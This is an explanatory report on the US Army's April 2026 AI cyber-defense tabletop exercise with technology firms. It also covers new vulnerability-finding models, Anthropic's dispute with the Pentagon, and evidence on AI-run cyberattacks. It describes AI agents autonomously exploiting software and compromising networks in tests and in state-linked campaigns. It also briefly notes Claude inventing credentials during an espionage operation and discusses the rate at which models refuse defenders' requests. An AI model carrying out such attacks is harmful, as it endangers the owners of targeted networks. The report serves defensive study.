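# The US Army's April 2026 exercise with technology companies on AI cyber defense

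## What happened at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026?

AI TTX 2.0 was a half-day exercise that the United States Army held at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026 to explore how artificial intelligence could help defend its computer networks. Senior executives from 14 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, met Army officers and civilian officials and talked through an imagined crisis in the Indo-Pacific in 2027. In that crisis, an adversary uses AI to attack Army networks faster than people can respond. The name is short for "artificial intelligence tabletop exercise", and "2.0" means it was the Army's second. The first, in September 2025, was not specifically about cyber defense.

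Most of the public record comes from three accounts. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) came out a week after the event. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* (2026) and Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) draw on a briefing that officials gave to journalists on Wednesday 29 April. All three rely heavily on Brandon Pugh, the civilian principal cyber advisor to the Secretary of the Army, and Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, which runs, defends and attacks computer networks. This section therefore largely gives the organisers' version of the day.

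### Tabletop exercises, agents, and the step from detection to response

A tabletop exercise is a discussion. A moderator describes a crisis, the participants explain what they would do, and others in the room question them. Nobody attacks or defends a real system, so the format is cheap to run and lets people think about events that have not happened yet. However, it cannot show whether a particular tool would have worked.

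Federal agencies had already tried the format with AI companies. In June 2024, a unit of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency for cyber defense, ran such an exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). That exercise dealt mainly with how to respond when someone hacks a system that contains AI. In the April 2026 exercise, the attacker used AI, and the Army wanted to know whether defenders could also use AI to counter the attack.

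The AI in question is mostly agents. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no step-by-step instruction, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. The agent reads some information, chooses an action, carries it out with one of its tools, looks at the result and chooses again. Systems built this way are called "agentic". Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues write in *The Cyber Defense Review* that people now use these words for autonomous "or partially autonomous" systems that are built on large language models and can act without direct human oversight. The term therefore covers both an agent that blocks an intruder by itself and one that drafts the order and waits for a human signature.

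Whether an agent may do the second thing matters because cyber defenders distinguish between detection and response. Suppose that a supply clerk's account logs in at night from an unfamiliar country and begins copying files. Detection means noticing this and raising an alert, while response means acting to stop it, for instance by locking the account or cutting the clerk's computer off from the network. A false alarm wastes an analyst's time and does little other harm, but a mistaken response can lock out a clerk who really is travelling or disconnect a headquarters in the middle of an operation.

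Pugh told reporters that AI already helps detect intrusions on the department's networks. "We're fantastic at leveraging AI for detection," he said, according to Breaking Defense. He now wanted agents that also respond to the attacks they detect. Eubank said that AI tools can find and exploit vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its settings, faster than people can repair them. The traditional remedy is to install software makers' repairs, or patches, more quickly, but Eubank said that telling somebody to "patch faster" is "just unrealistic" when attackers use agents.

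### The Army's exercise, in the department's building

The Pentagon is the headquarters of the Department of Defense, which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025. The Army, rather than the department as a whole, convened the April exercise.

Most of the US military consists of services and combatant commands. The services (the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force) recruit, train and equip forces, and the combatant commands employ them in operations, according to FDD (2024), a monograph from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington policy institute. US Cyber Command is the combatant command for cyberspace. Its missions include defending the department's information networks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), and four service components provide its forces. These are Army Cyber Command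 and its counterparts from the Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force.

Army Cyber Command thus serves both the Army and US Cyber Command. It dates from 2010 and is based at Fort Gordon, Georgia. One of its four main tasks, according to US Cyber Command, is to build, operate and maintain the Army's own networks. It also forms the Army's part of US Cyber Command, and its commander also heads a joint force headquarters for cyber operations.

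This arrangement partly explains why a single service would hold an exercise on a problem they all share. FDD points out that for other kinds of fighting, one service has the main responsibility for raising forces. The Army and Navy fly many aircraft, for example, but preparing US troops for air combat is primarily the Air Force's job. Cyberspace has no lead service. The Army trains and equips its own cyber defenders and has its own networks to look after.

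Pugh's office hosted the exercise. Pugh advises the Secretary of the Army and the Army's chief of staff on cyber readiness, budget, capabilities and strategy, according to *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* (2026), a report by AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. The department as a whole has its own principal cyber advisor, Katie Sutton, according to Garrett's *Honorable Sutton and Pugh Engage with Army Cyber Leaders and Soldiers* (2026). US Cyber Command, Army Cyber Command and the Army Cyber Institute, a research centre at the military academy at West Point, took part in the exercise as partner organisations. The Army could act on the results within its own networks and budget, but it could not commit the other services to do the same.

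### Fourteen companies in half a day

Dan Driscoll, the Secretary of the Army, gave the opening remarks. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private policy organisation, designed and moderated the exercise, and its president, Ylli Bajraktari, attended. Photographs in the U.S. Army account show that Brent Ingraham, the assistant secretary responsible for what the Army buys, was also there.

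Axios names twelve of the companies. Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI build AI models, sell cloud computing or do both. CrowdStrike, Darktrace, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, Veria Labs and Wiz are security firms. The other two are Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that does much of its business with the government, and Mattermost Federal, which sells collaboration software to public agencies. Two more participants asked officials not to name them. Anthropic, whose Mythos Preview model had alarmed officials in Washington earlier that month, is not among the twelve Axios names; the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk.

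Twelve and two make 14, which is also the Army's figure. Pugh described the exercise in August 2026 at TechNet Augusta, a conference in Georgia. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) reports him as saying that 15 companies came, but AFCEA, which ran the conference, quotes him directly as saying 14. The higher figure is probably a slip, perhaps a confusion with the September 2025 exercise, which about 15 chief executives attended.

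SCSP ran the event, which journalists and officials have called a wargame, more like a seminar. Each of the 14 executives suggested ways to handle the imagined conflict, and military officers and officials then asked questions, Breaking Defense reports. SCSP did not attempt the blow-by-blow simulation used in many wargames, in which opposing teams take turns making moves and umpires rule on what each move achieves. If half a day means about four hours, each company had under about 17 minutes, including questions, because opening remarks took some of the time. That is enough time to propose an approach and defend it briefly, but not to work through how a tool would behave on a particular Army network.

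### The scenario and the two problems

The participants had to imagine an Indo-Pacific crisis in 2027 in which an adversary, unnamed in the published accounts, was already waging cyber war on the US military's networks. The adversary used AI to fire what Pugh, quoted in Breaking Defense, called "salvo after salvo" of attacks, which kept adapting to the Army's defenses, arguably too fast for a human defender. In practice, adapting would mean that when the defenders close one way in, the attacking system detects the failure and tries another without waiting for a human operator to think.

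The April accounts stress speed and adaptation and give no number of attacks. In August, Pugh emphasized volume, and AFCEA quotes him describing an adversary with "thousands of autonomous cyber attacks at us simultaneously". The two versions are compatible, but they describe different difficulties. A defender needs capacity to handle thousands of simple attacks at once, whereas a few attacks that learn call for quick judgement, which extra capacity alone will not supply.

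SCSP and the Army gave the executives two problems. One was to develop agentic tools that would improve cyber defense across all of the Army's networks. The other was to overcome the weaknesses that arise because those networks mix different kinds of equipment, include legacy systems, and have been modernized unevenly, according to the U.S. Army account.

Each of these conditions helps an attacker. Products from different makers often record events in different formats and accept different commands, so a defender struggles to see the whole network at once. The makers of old systems may have stopped issuing patches for them. Where only part of a network is modern, an intruder can enter through the weaker part and move from there into the rest. The second problem limits any solution to the first, since an agent can protect only systems whose records it can read and whose settings it can change.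 A tool that performs well on a company's modern, uniform network might work on only a fraction of the Army's.

Pugh also told the participants that they were not there to write new requirements from scratch. He wanted AI capabilities that already existed and that the Army could deploy across a large organisation, perhaps after some adjustment. Military purchasing usually begins with a written requirement. Industry then develops a product to meet it, and the process can take years. Considering only existing capabilities suits an organisation that wants to move quickly, but it also steers the discussion towards what the companies in the room already had to offer.

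According to Axios, much of the discussion was about how newer AI models speed up the discovery of vulnerabilities, and how the Army could use the same models to protect its own systems. The group also discussed which processes the Army might eventually automate completely, how a defender might lure and manipulate an adversary's AI agents, and how this deception could work together with automated defenses. It also discussed policy gaps that might delay the adoption of AI across the Army.

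Luring and manipulating an enemy's agents is defensive when it happens on the defender's own networks, after the intruder has arrived. Officials told reporters that the exercise dealt with how AI could secure the Army's networks, not how the military might use it offensively. The day after the exercise, Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) described US Cyber Command's separate efforts to use AI in offensive operations against foreign targets. A major concern among outsiders is that a system might strike civilian infrastructure by mistake.

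### What officials said they took away

Eubank told reporters that he had written down 19 things during the exercise, "and none of them are a product". None of the three accounts gives the full list, but Eubank said it included changes to policy, procedures and organisation, which mattered more to him than any software: "This is about the human workforce. It's about organizational structure." He said the biggest lesson for his command was that it had to decide how much risk to accept when it uses agents. This led to the Army's proposal for a "risk continuum", a scale of how much an agent may do without human approval.

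In the U.S. Army account, Eubank distinguished between human speed, machine speed and organisational speed. Software can raise machine speed, but an agent that finds an intruder in seconds is of little help if it must then wait hours for several offices to approve disconnecting a server. The companies seem to have offered sympathy as well as advice, since Eubank said many of the executives had "struggled with the same things we struggle with".

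Pugh had invited the companies to point to existing tools, but the general who would have to use those tools came away talking about staff, structure and risk. Both men may have got what they wanted, because the Army also announced purchases. Breaking Defense reports that the Army planned to quickly acquire some of the AI tools the exercise had suggested, using money it had already set aside, and give them to two cyber defense units for testing. Axios writes instead that the Army would begin fielding and testing "two potential units" of agentic AI tools, which would mean that the units were what the Army was testing. The Breaking Defense version is likelier, since the Army ordinarily uses "unit" to mean a body of soldiers and its own account also speaks of delivering tools to "operational units".

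The accounts also differ slightly on timing. According to the U.S. Army, the service intended to pilot promising capabilities within 30 to 90 days, using Army Cyber Command's existing authority to build and try out prototypes quickly and programs such as FUZE, one of the secretary's initiatives for faster purchasing. Units in the field would receive the tools shortly afterwards. Read literally, the 90-day limit meant pilots had to begin by late July 2026, if the count starts on the day of the exercise. Axios reports a looser commitment, in which Army Cyber Command would use its internal testing lab to try new tools, "potentially in 30- to 90-day cycles", before moving them into formal procurement. A cycle can start at any time, so on this reading the Army promised short trials without saying when the first would begin. Project Griffin, the first pilot to reach industry, did so in August.

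## Why did the Army hold the exercise, and why then?

The Army's hurry to begin pilots has two possible explanations. The exercise may have been the next step in an AI program that the Army had run since the previous autumn, in which case it would probably have gone ahead that spring whatever else happened. Or the Army may have been reacting to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, two AI models that appeared 20 and 13 days before the exercise and could help people find flaws in software.

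### An AI program that began in September 2025

Driscoll hosted the first AI tabletop exercise on 16 September 2025. According to the U.S. Army, about 15 chief executives attended, from companies worth more than $15 trillion combined. The meeting led to Project ARIA (Army Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence), under David Fitzgerald, the deputy under secretary of the Army.

The U.S. Army's *Harnessing AI for the future* (2026) describes ARIA's first three teams. Team Gray is building agents to automate much of the paperwork for planning and spending the Army's budget. Team Black is building a "model armory" where soldiers can request an AI capability for a particular task and get one that works even where an enemy has disrupted communications. Team Yellowstone, which started at Anniston Army Depot, is building an agent that predicts when equipment will need maintenance, so that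 parts arrive before a vehicle breaks down.

None of these projects concerns cyber defense, but the Army was already looking for more. The first three teams spent three months writing plans, which senior leaders then approved. *Army leaders seeking new nominations for AI-enabled solutions through Project ARIA* (Song, 2026) reports that on 23 January 2026 the Army asked its staff to nominate problems for the next set of projects. Nominations were due by 6 February, and each needed a project leader of colonel's rank or the civilian equivalent. It is not public whether anyone nominated cyber defense. The Defense Department also had its own strategy that January for adopting AI faster.

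The Army also had good reason to choose cyber defense before April. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published that December, reports how the company's models scored on capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants break into deliberately flawed systems to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and a newer OpenAI model scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue. An official planning a second exercise over the winter could have seen that AI models were quickly getting better at hacking, even without having heard of Mythos Preview.

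### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical account Anthropic published the same day, reports that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, meaning flaws unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not specifically train the model to attack software. According to the paper, the ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

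The researchers placed a program and its source code in a container, a closed-off computing environment with no internet access. They ran Mythos Preview there as an agent and essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The agent read the code, identified places where a flaw might lie, and ran the program to check, repeating this until it either stopped without a finding or wrote a report with a demonstration attack. The researchers assigned each of hundreds of copies a different file to keep them from finding the same flaw, starting with the files that the model had rated most likely to contain one. A final copy of the model then filtered out trivial reports, and human experts checked the most serious of the rest before Anthropic notified the software's maintainers.

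This search could catch flaws like one in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. In that table, the number 65,535 means "no slice". Normal video has only a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with so many that one is numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of the picture and writes data where it should not. The flaw was 16 years old, and automated testing tools had run the relevant line of code five million times without catching it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

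Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn the FFmpeg flaw into a working attack. They considered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, more serious because it let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost under $50. Because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, the fairer figure is the cost of all thousand runs on OpenBSD, which was just under $20,000. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings.

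The largest change was in exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, the researchers ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points to roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 got no higher than the third step, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

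Two other findings were arguably more worrying for the Army. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit by morning, so mounting an attack now required less skill. The model could also write exploits for publicly known flaws that many users had not yet patched. Such flaws are common in networks of old, unevenly updated equipment, like the one the April participants discussed.

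All these results come from Anthropic, which makes the model, and outsiders could check only a few at the time. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic kept the details secret. For some of them it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets it prove later that it already had the report. The claim to have found thousands of serious vulnerabilities was also partly an extrapolation. Human experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, but Anthropic sent them the reports it considered most serious, and agreement might be lower for the rest. The flaws in FFmpeg and OpenBSD are better confirmed, since both projects' maintainers accepted and fixed them.

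Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to the model only to 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before rival models became as capable. It also committed up to $100 million in credits to pay for their use. Five of the partners (Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks) had had at least three weeks to try the model when they sent executives to the Army's exercise. Anthropic did not attend. By October 2026 it had moved on to successors such as Claude Mythos 5.1, which it offers to vetted security professionals.

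### GPT-5.4-Cyber

OpenAI followed on 14 April with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.4 that it described as "cyber-permissive". The model refuses fewer security requests than a standard model, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). To find out whether a flaw is dangerous, a defender may have to write the same attack that a criminal would. Standard models refuse many such requests because they cannot tell defenders from criminals. GPT-5.4-Cyber can also analyse compiled programs, the form in which companies ship most commercial software, without the source code.

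OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published in May, illustrated the difference with examples from the company's next generation of models. When a user asked for a demonstration attack on a published flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a tool to check for affected versions. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the attack but still would not try it on a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to do that. Refusals were still a problem for many defenders in August, when Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described high refusal rates across the leading models.

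A model that refuses less needs tighter control over who can use it. OpenAI had started a vetting program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. According to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026), individuals prove their identity with a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company named Persona processes. Organisations apply through OpenAI. Approved users get fewer refusals from the ordinary models. To get GPT-5.4-Cyber, applicants had to give further proof that they were legitimate defenders, and OpenAI at first limited the model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

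OpenAI also warned that it might limit use where it could not see what the customer was doing, for example when it has agreed not to keep the customer's data. This could be a problem for an army, which has reason not to let a supplier watch it look for weaknesses in its own networks.

Two companies from the exercise, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, had joined OpenAI's program by 16 April, as OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) shows. They were also Glasswing partners, so they dealt with both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, far more than Anthropic did. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. GPT-5.5-Cyber superseded OpenAI's earlier model ten days after the exercise,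 followed by GPT-5.6-Cyber in August and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November.

### Did the new models prompt the exercise?

Axios described the exercise as part of Washington's scramble to prepare for AI-driven attacks after the two releases, but didn't claim that the releases had caused the exercise. Officials said much of the discussion was about newer models' skill at finding vulnerabilities. Eubank's remarks to reporters also suggest that he had recently changed his mind about the timing: "What we thought was probably 12-to-18 months out has arrived today". The Army was also moving faster. After the September exercise, ARIA's teams took about four months to get approved plans, whereas in April officials spoke of pilots within 30 to 90 days.

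The Army gives a different account of the exercise's origins, describing it as a continuation of the one in September and mentioning neither model. The omission is weak evidence that the models didn't prompt the exercise, because officials had reasons not to name them even if they had both in mind. Naming Mythos Preview would have drawn attention to a company that the department was fighting in court, and naming GPT-5.4-Cyber would have looked like an endorsement of a product whose maker was at the exercise.

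The practical arrangements suggest more strongly that planning began before the Mythos announcement. Pugh's office had to find a date that suited top executives from 14 companies, the Secretary of the Army and several commands, while SCSP had to write a scenario and a program for the day. A determined office could do this in the 20 days after the announcement, but that would be fast for the Pentagon, and 13 days would be even faster. Breaking Defense also reports that the Army intended to buy the first tools with rapid-procurement money "set aside beforehand", and officials do not usually reserve money for the results of a meeting they have only just decided to hold. But "beforehand" could mean a week or a year, and neither the Army nor SCSP has published the date of the invitations, which would settle the question.

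The date of the scenario is slight further evidence that it was written before the Mythos announcement. SCSP set its imagined crisis in 2027. Before they changed their minds that spring, Eubank's staff had expected this kind of AI to arrive in twelve to eighteen months, which, counted from April 2026, would be between April and October 2027. The designers could, however, have picked the following year for many other reasons.

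The Army had probably decided to hold a second exercise, and perhaps to devote it to cyber defense, before either model came out. The models then gave the participants something concrete to discuss and made the Army less willing to wait. The Army may instead have rushed to react to Mythos Preview, but then its earlier search for new AI projects and the reserved money would be coincidences.

### Why was Anthropic not on the list?

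Anthropic, whose model did most to cause the alarm, is not among the twelve participants that officials named. It was probably absent, though it could be one of the two other participants that asked for anonymity. On the day of the exercise, Anthropic was under a Defense Department designation as a supply-chain risk, which bars it from defense contracts, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Appeals Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Shed 'Supply Chain Risk' Label* (2026). The designation did not obviously forbid inviting Anthropic to a half-day discussion, but the Army wanted to hear about tools it could buy within weeks, and it could not buy Anthropic's. If Anthropic did attend, its position would have given it good reason to ask for anonymity.

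The dispute was about who decides how the military may use an AI model. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon then sought to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). When the talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth soon after labelled it a supply-chain risk, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

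The department made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts, which is why the company has both won and lost. The law reports identify the designations by the sections of the US Code they rest on.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
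| Status on 27 April 2026 | Blocked since 26 March | In force |
| Main ruling | August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

On 8 April, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the appeals court declined to suspend the section 4713 designation. It accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while the case continued and promised to work quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 22 April, five days before the exercise, Anthropic asked the court to overturn the designation, arguing that it was retaliation for the company's refusal (Berg, 2026, *Anthropic Slams Hegseth's Security Risk Label At DC Circ*).

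Meanwhile, Axios reported in its story on the exercise that White House officials were working on a way around the Pentagon's designation, partly to give more of the government access to Mythos. The two positions can be consistent, because an agency can use a model to search its own software for flaws, and check the results, without depending on that model during a military operation. The White House's plan is harder to reconcile with the idea that the company itself is too dangerous to do business with.

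The government's case is that Claude's built-in restrictions, together with the unresolved contract dispute, could make it unreliable in military operations. Two of the three appeals judges agreed that the department had enough evidence to conclude this, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). They also rejected Anthropic's claims that the department had violated its rights to free speech and due process. The concern about reliability is reasonable as far as it goes, because a commander who relies on a tool needs to know that it will not refuse an order, however good the supplier's intentions.

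Anthropic replies that the government should simply not buy a product it finds unsuitable. At a hearing in May, its lawyer argued that the law required Hegseth to try less intrusive measures before using a label normally reserved for companies from hostile countries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in September, similarly wrote that the government cannot use this law to blacklist a contractor for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News reports. In her view, the law covers suppliers who might do harm in secret, not a company that announces its limits in advance.

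In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin went further and questioned the government's motives. She found that it had acted from a "desire to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'", without any stated reason to think the company would sabotage its own model. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that in September the government told the appeals court that her decision had no bearing on the other case, because the two designations are distinct actions under different statutes. That is correct procedurally, but the judges did disagree. The appeals panel mainly considered whether the department could reasonably regard Claude as unreliable, whereas Lin looked at why the government had punished the company so publicly. Both could be right if the department was genuinely worried about Claude and then responded out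 of anger.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would grant the request, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As far as is publicly known, the request was still pending in early December and the section 4713 designation was still in force. The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and prevents defense contractors from using it in their Pentagon work.

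## Can AI-driven attacks outpace human defenders?

The crisis that the executives discussed in April was based on three claims about an attacker with AI: it can exploit a flaw sooner after finding it, run many attacks at once, and adapt to changes in the defense. By December 2026, there was good evidence for the claims about speed and volume. The evidence on adaptation is more limited because most tests have had no defender who fights back. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated networks or peacetime attacks on companies and civilian agencies.

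### From finding a flaw to using it

The most careful measurements come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models before and after their release. AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. Without human help, a model has to plan an attack on the range, carry out many steps in order and recover when one fails.

About two weeks before the April exercise, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company network. This range, or test network, was fairly easy. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, its designers had left a weak route for models to find, and it had no active defenders or security monitoring. By May, AISI reported, a newer version succeeded twice as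 often and also completed a second range, Cooling Tower. In December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest range so far.

| Range | Reported in 2026 | Model | Completed runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
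| Cooling Tower | May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defense agency, reviewed the design. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route, so the models had to find their own. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429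 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

It is harder now than in April to argue that human experts are better value than AI. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, calculated from AISI's figures that a human expert would do the same job more cheaply, quickly and reliably than Mythos Preview. That was plausible for a model that failed seven times in ten, but two models have since succeeded in every completed run on a harder network, and few security experts would work for fifteen hours for $168.

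Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the Zero Energy results. AISI switched off the safeguards OpenAI applies to the public version, so ordinary customers would not get these results. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they were roughly in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold, so the runs were a better measure of moving through a network than of breaking into one. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

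For the Army, the test's most important limit is that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team to notice the intruder and respond. AISI measured how fast a model works when nobody interrupts it, and even then a typical run lasted most of a day. A competent security team working in shifts would have had time to notice something. But AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed.

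Models are also finding flaws in real software. The evaluation firm Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software and mobile systems. Assuming both models cost the same per unit of text, its successful runs were also substantially cheaper.

The effect on software makers is already visible. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said on 3 November that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. But officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). One likely reason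 is that defenders do much of the searching so they can fix what they find. Each fix can still help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was and anyone slow to install it remains exposed.

The best evidence of speed in a real attack comes from Microsoft, which reported in October that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had used AI agents in an operation against customers of ConnectWise, a software supplier. In several cases the group gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). A skilled human team might match that speed against a weak target, but could not easily do so against many targets on the same day.

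### One attacker, many targets

A year earlier, AI-run campaigns were much smaller. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage operation by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points. It also admitted that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. Several security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical traces that would let others check the story, and some doubted that the AI had worked as independently as the company said.

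The campaigns of autumn 2026 are better documented and larger. Storm-0940's agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 cloud tenants, the separate spaces where a cloud provider's customers keep their data and programs. CrowdStrike, one of the companies at the April exercise, described an October campaign by another China-based group, Vapor Panda, against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents. The attackers got far enough to plant malware at nine of them, or fewer than one in twenty. Even that low success rate is a good return if each attempt takes few resources.

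Both groups used ARTEX, a free program that its developers released in July 2026. It is made for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The operator sets a goal, and ARTEX works towards it as an agent and can attack many targets in parallel. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls such programs "agentic offensive frameworks".

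The code-sharing site GitHub removed ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but this did little to stop its spread. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

Three government agencies then issued warnings within a fortnight. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the attacks' low cost mainly to free frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. A week later, the US agency CISA said in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal civilian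 agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations.

The FBI followed on 5 December. It described campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. (The FBI now writes "super intelligence" where others write "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order.)

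Nobody has reliably measured the rise. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that the FBI gave no count of incidents and that a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. CISA also did not separate failed attempts from break-ins. Greig lists the Defense Department among several departments with recent cyber incidents, but CISA's alert covers civilian agencies and does not connect the military incident with AI.

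A more basic problem with applying these figures to the Army is that they count organisations, and an attacker who tries 2,250 of them may spend little effort on each. In Pugh's August version of the scenario, thousands of attacks hit one organisation at the same time. An attacker could concentrate its agents in this way, and CISA has found that the frameworks already increase the variety of routes that attackers try. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, a thousand attempts would cost about $168,000, which is very little for a state. But attacks on a single network overlap, so if twenty agents try the same locked account, the defender receives twenty alerts about one problem.

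### An illustration: 3,000 intrusions and 50 analysts

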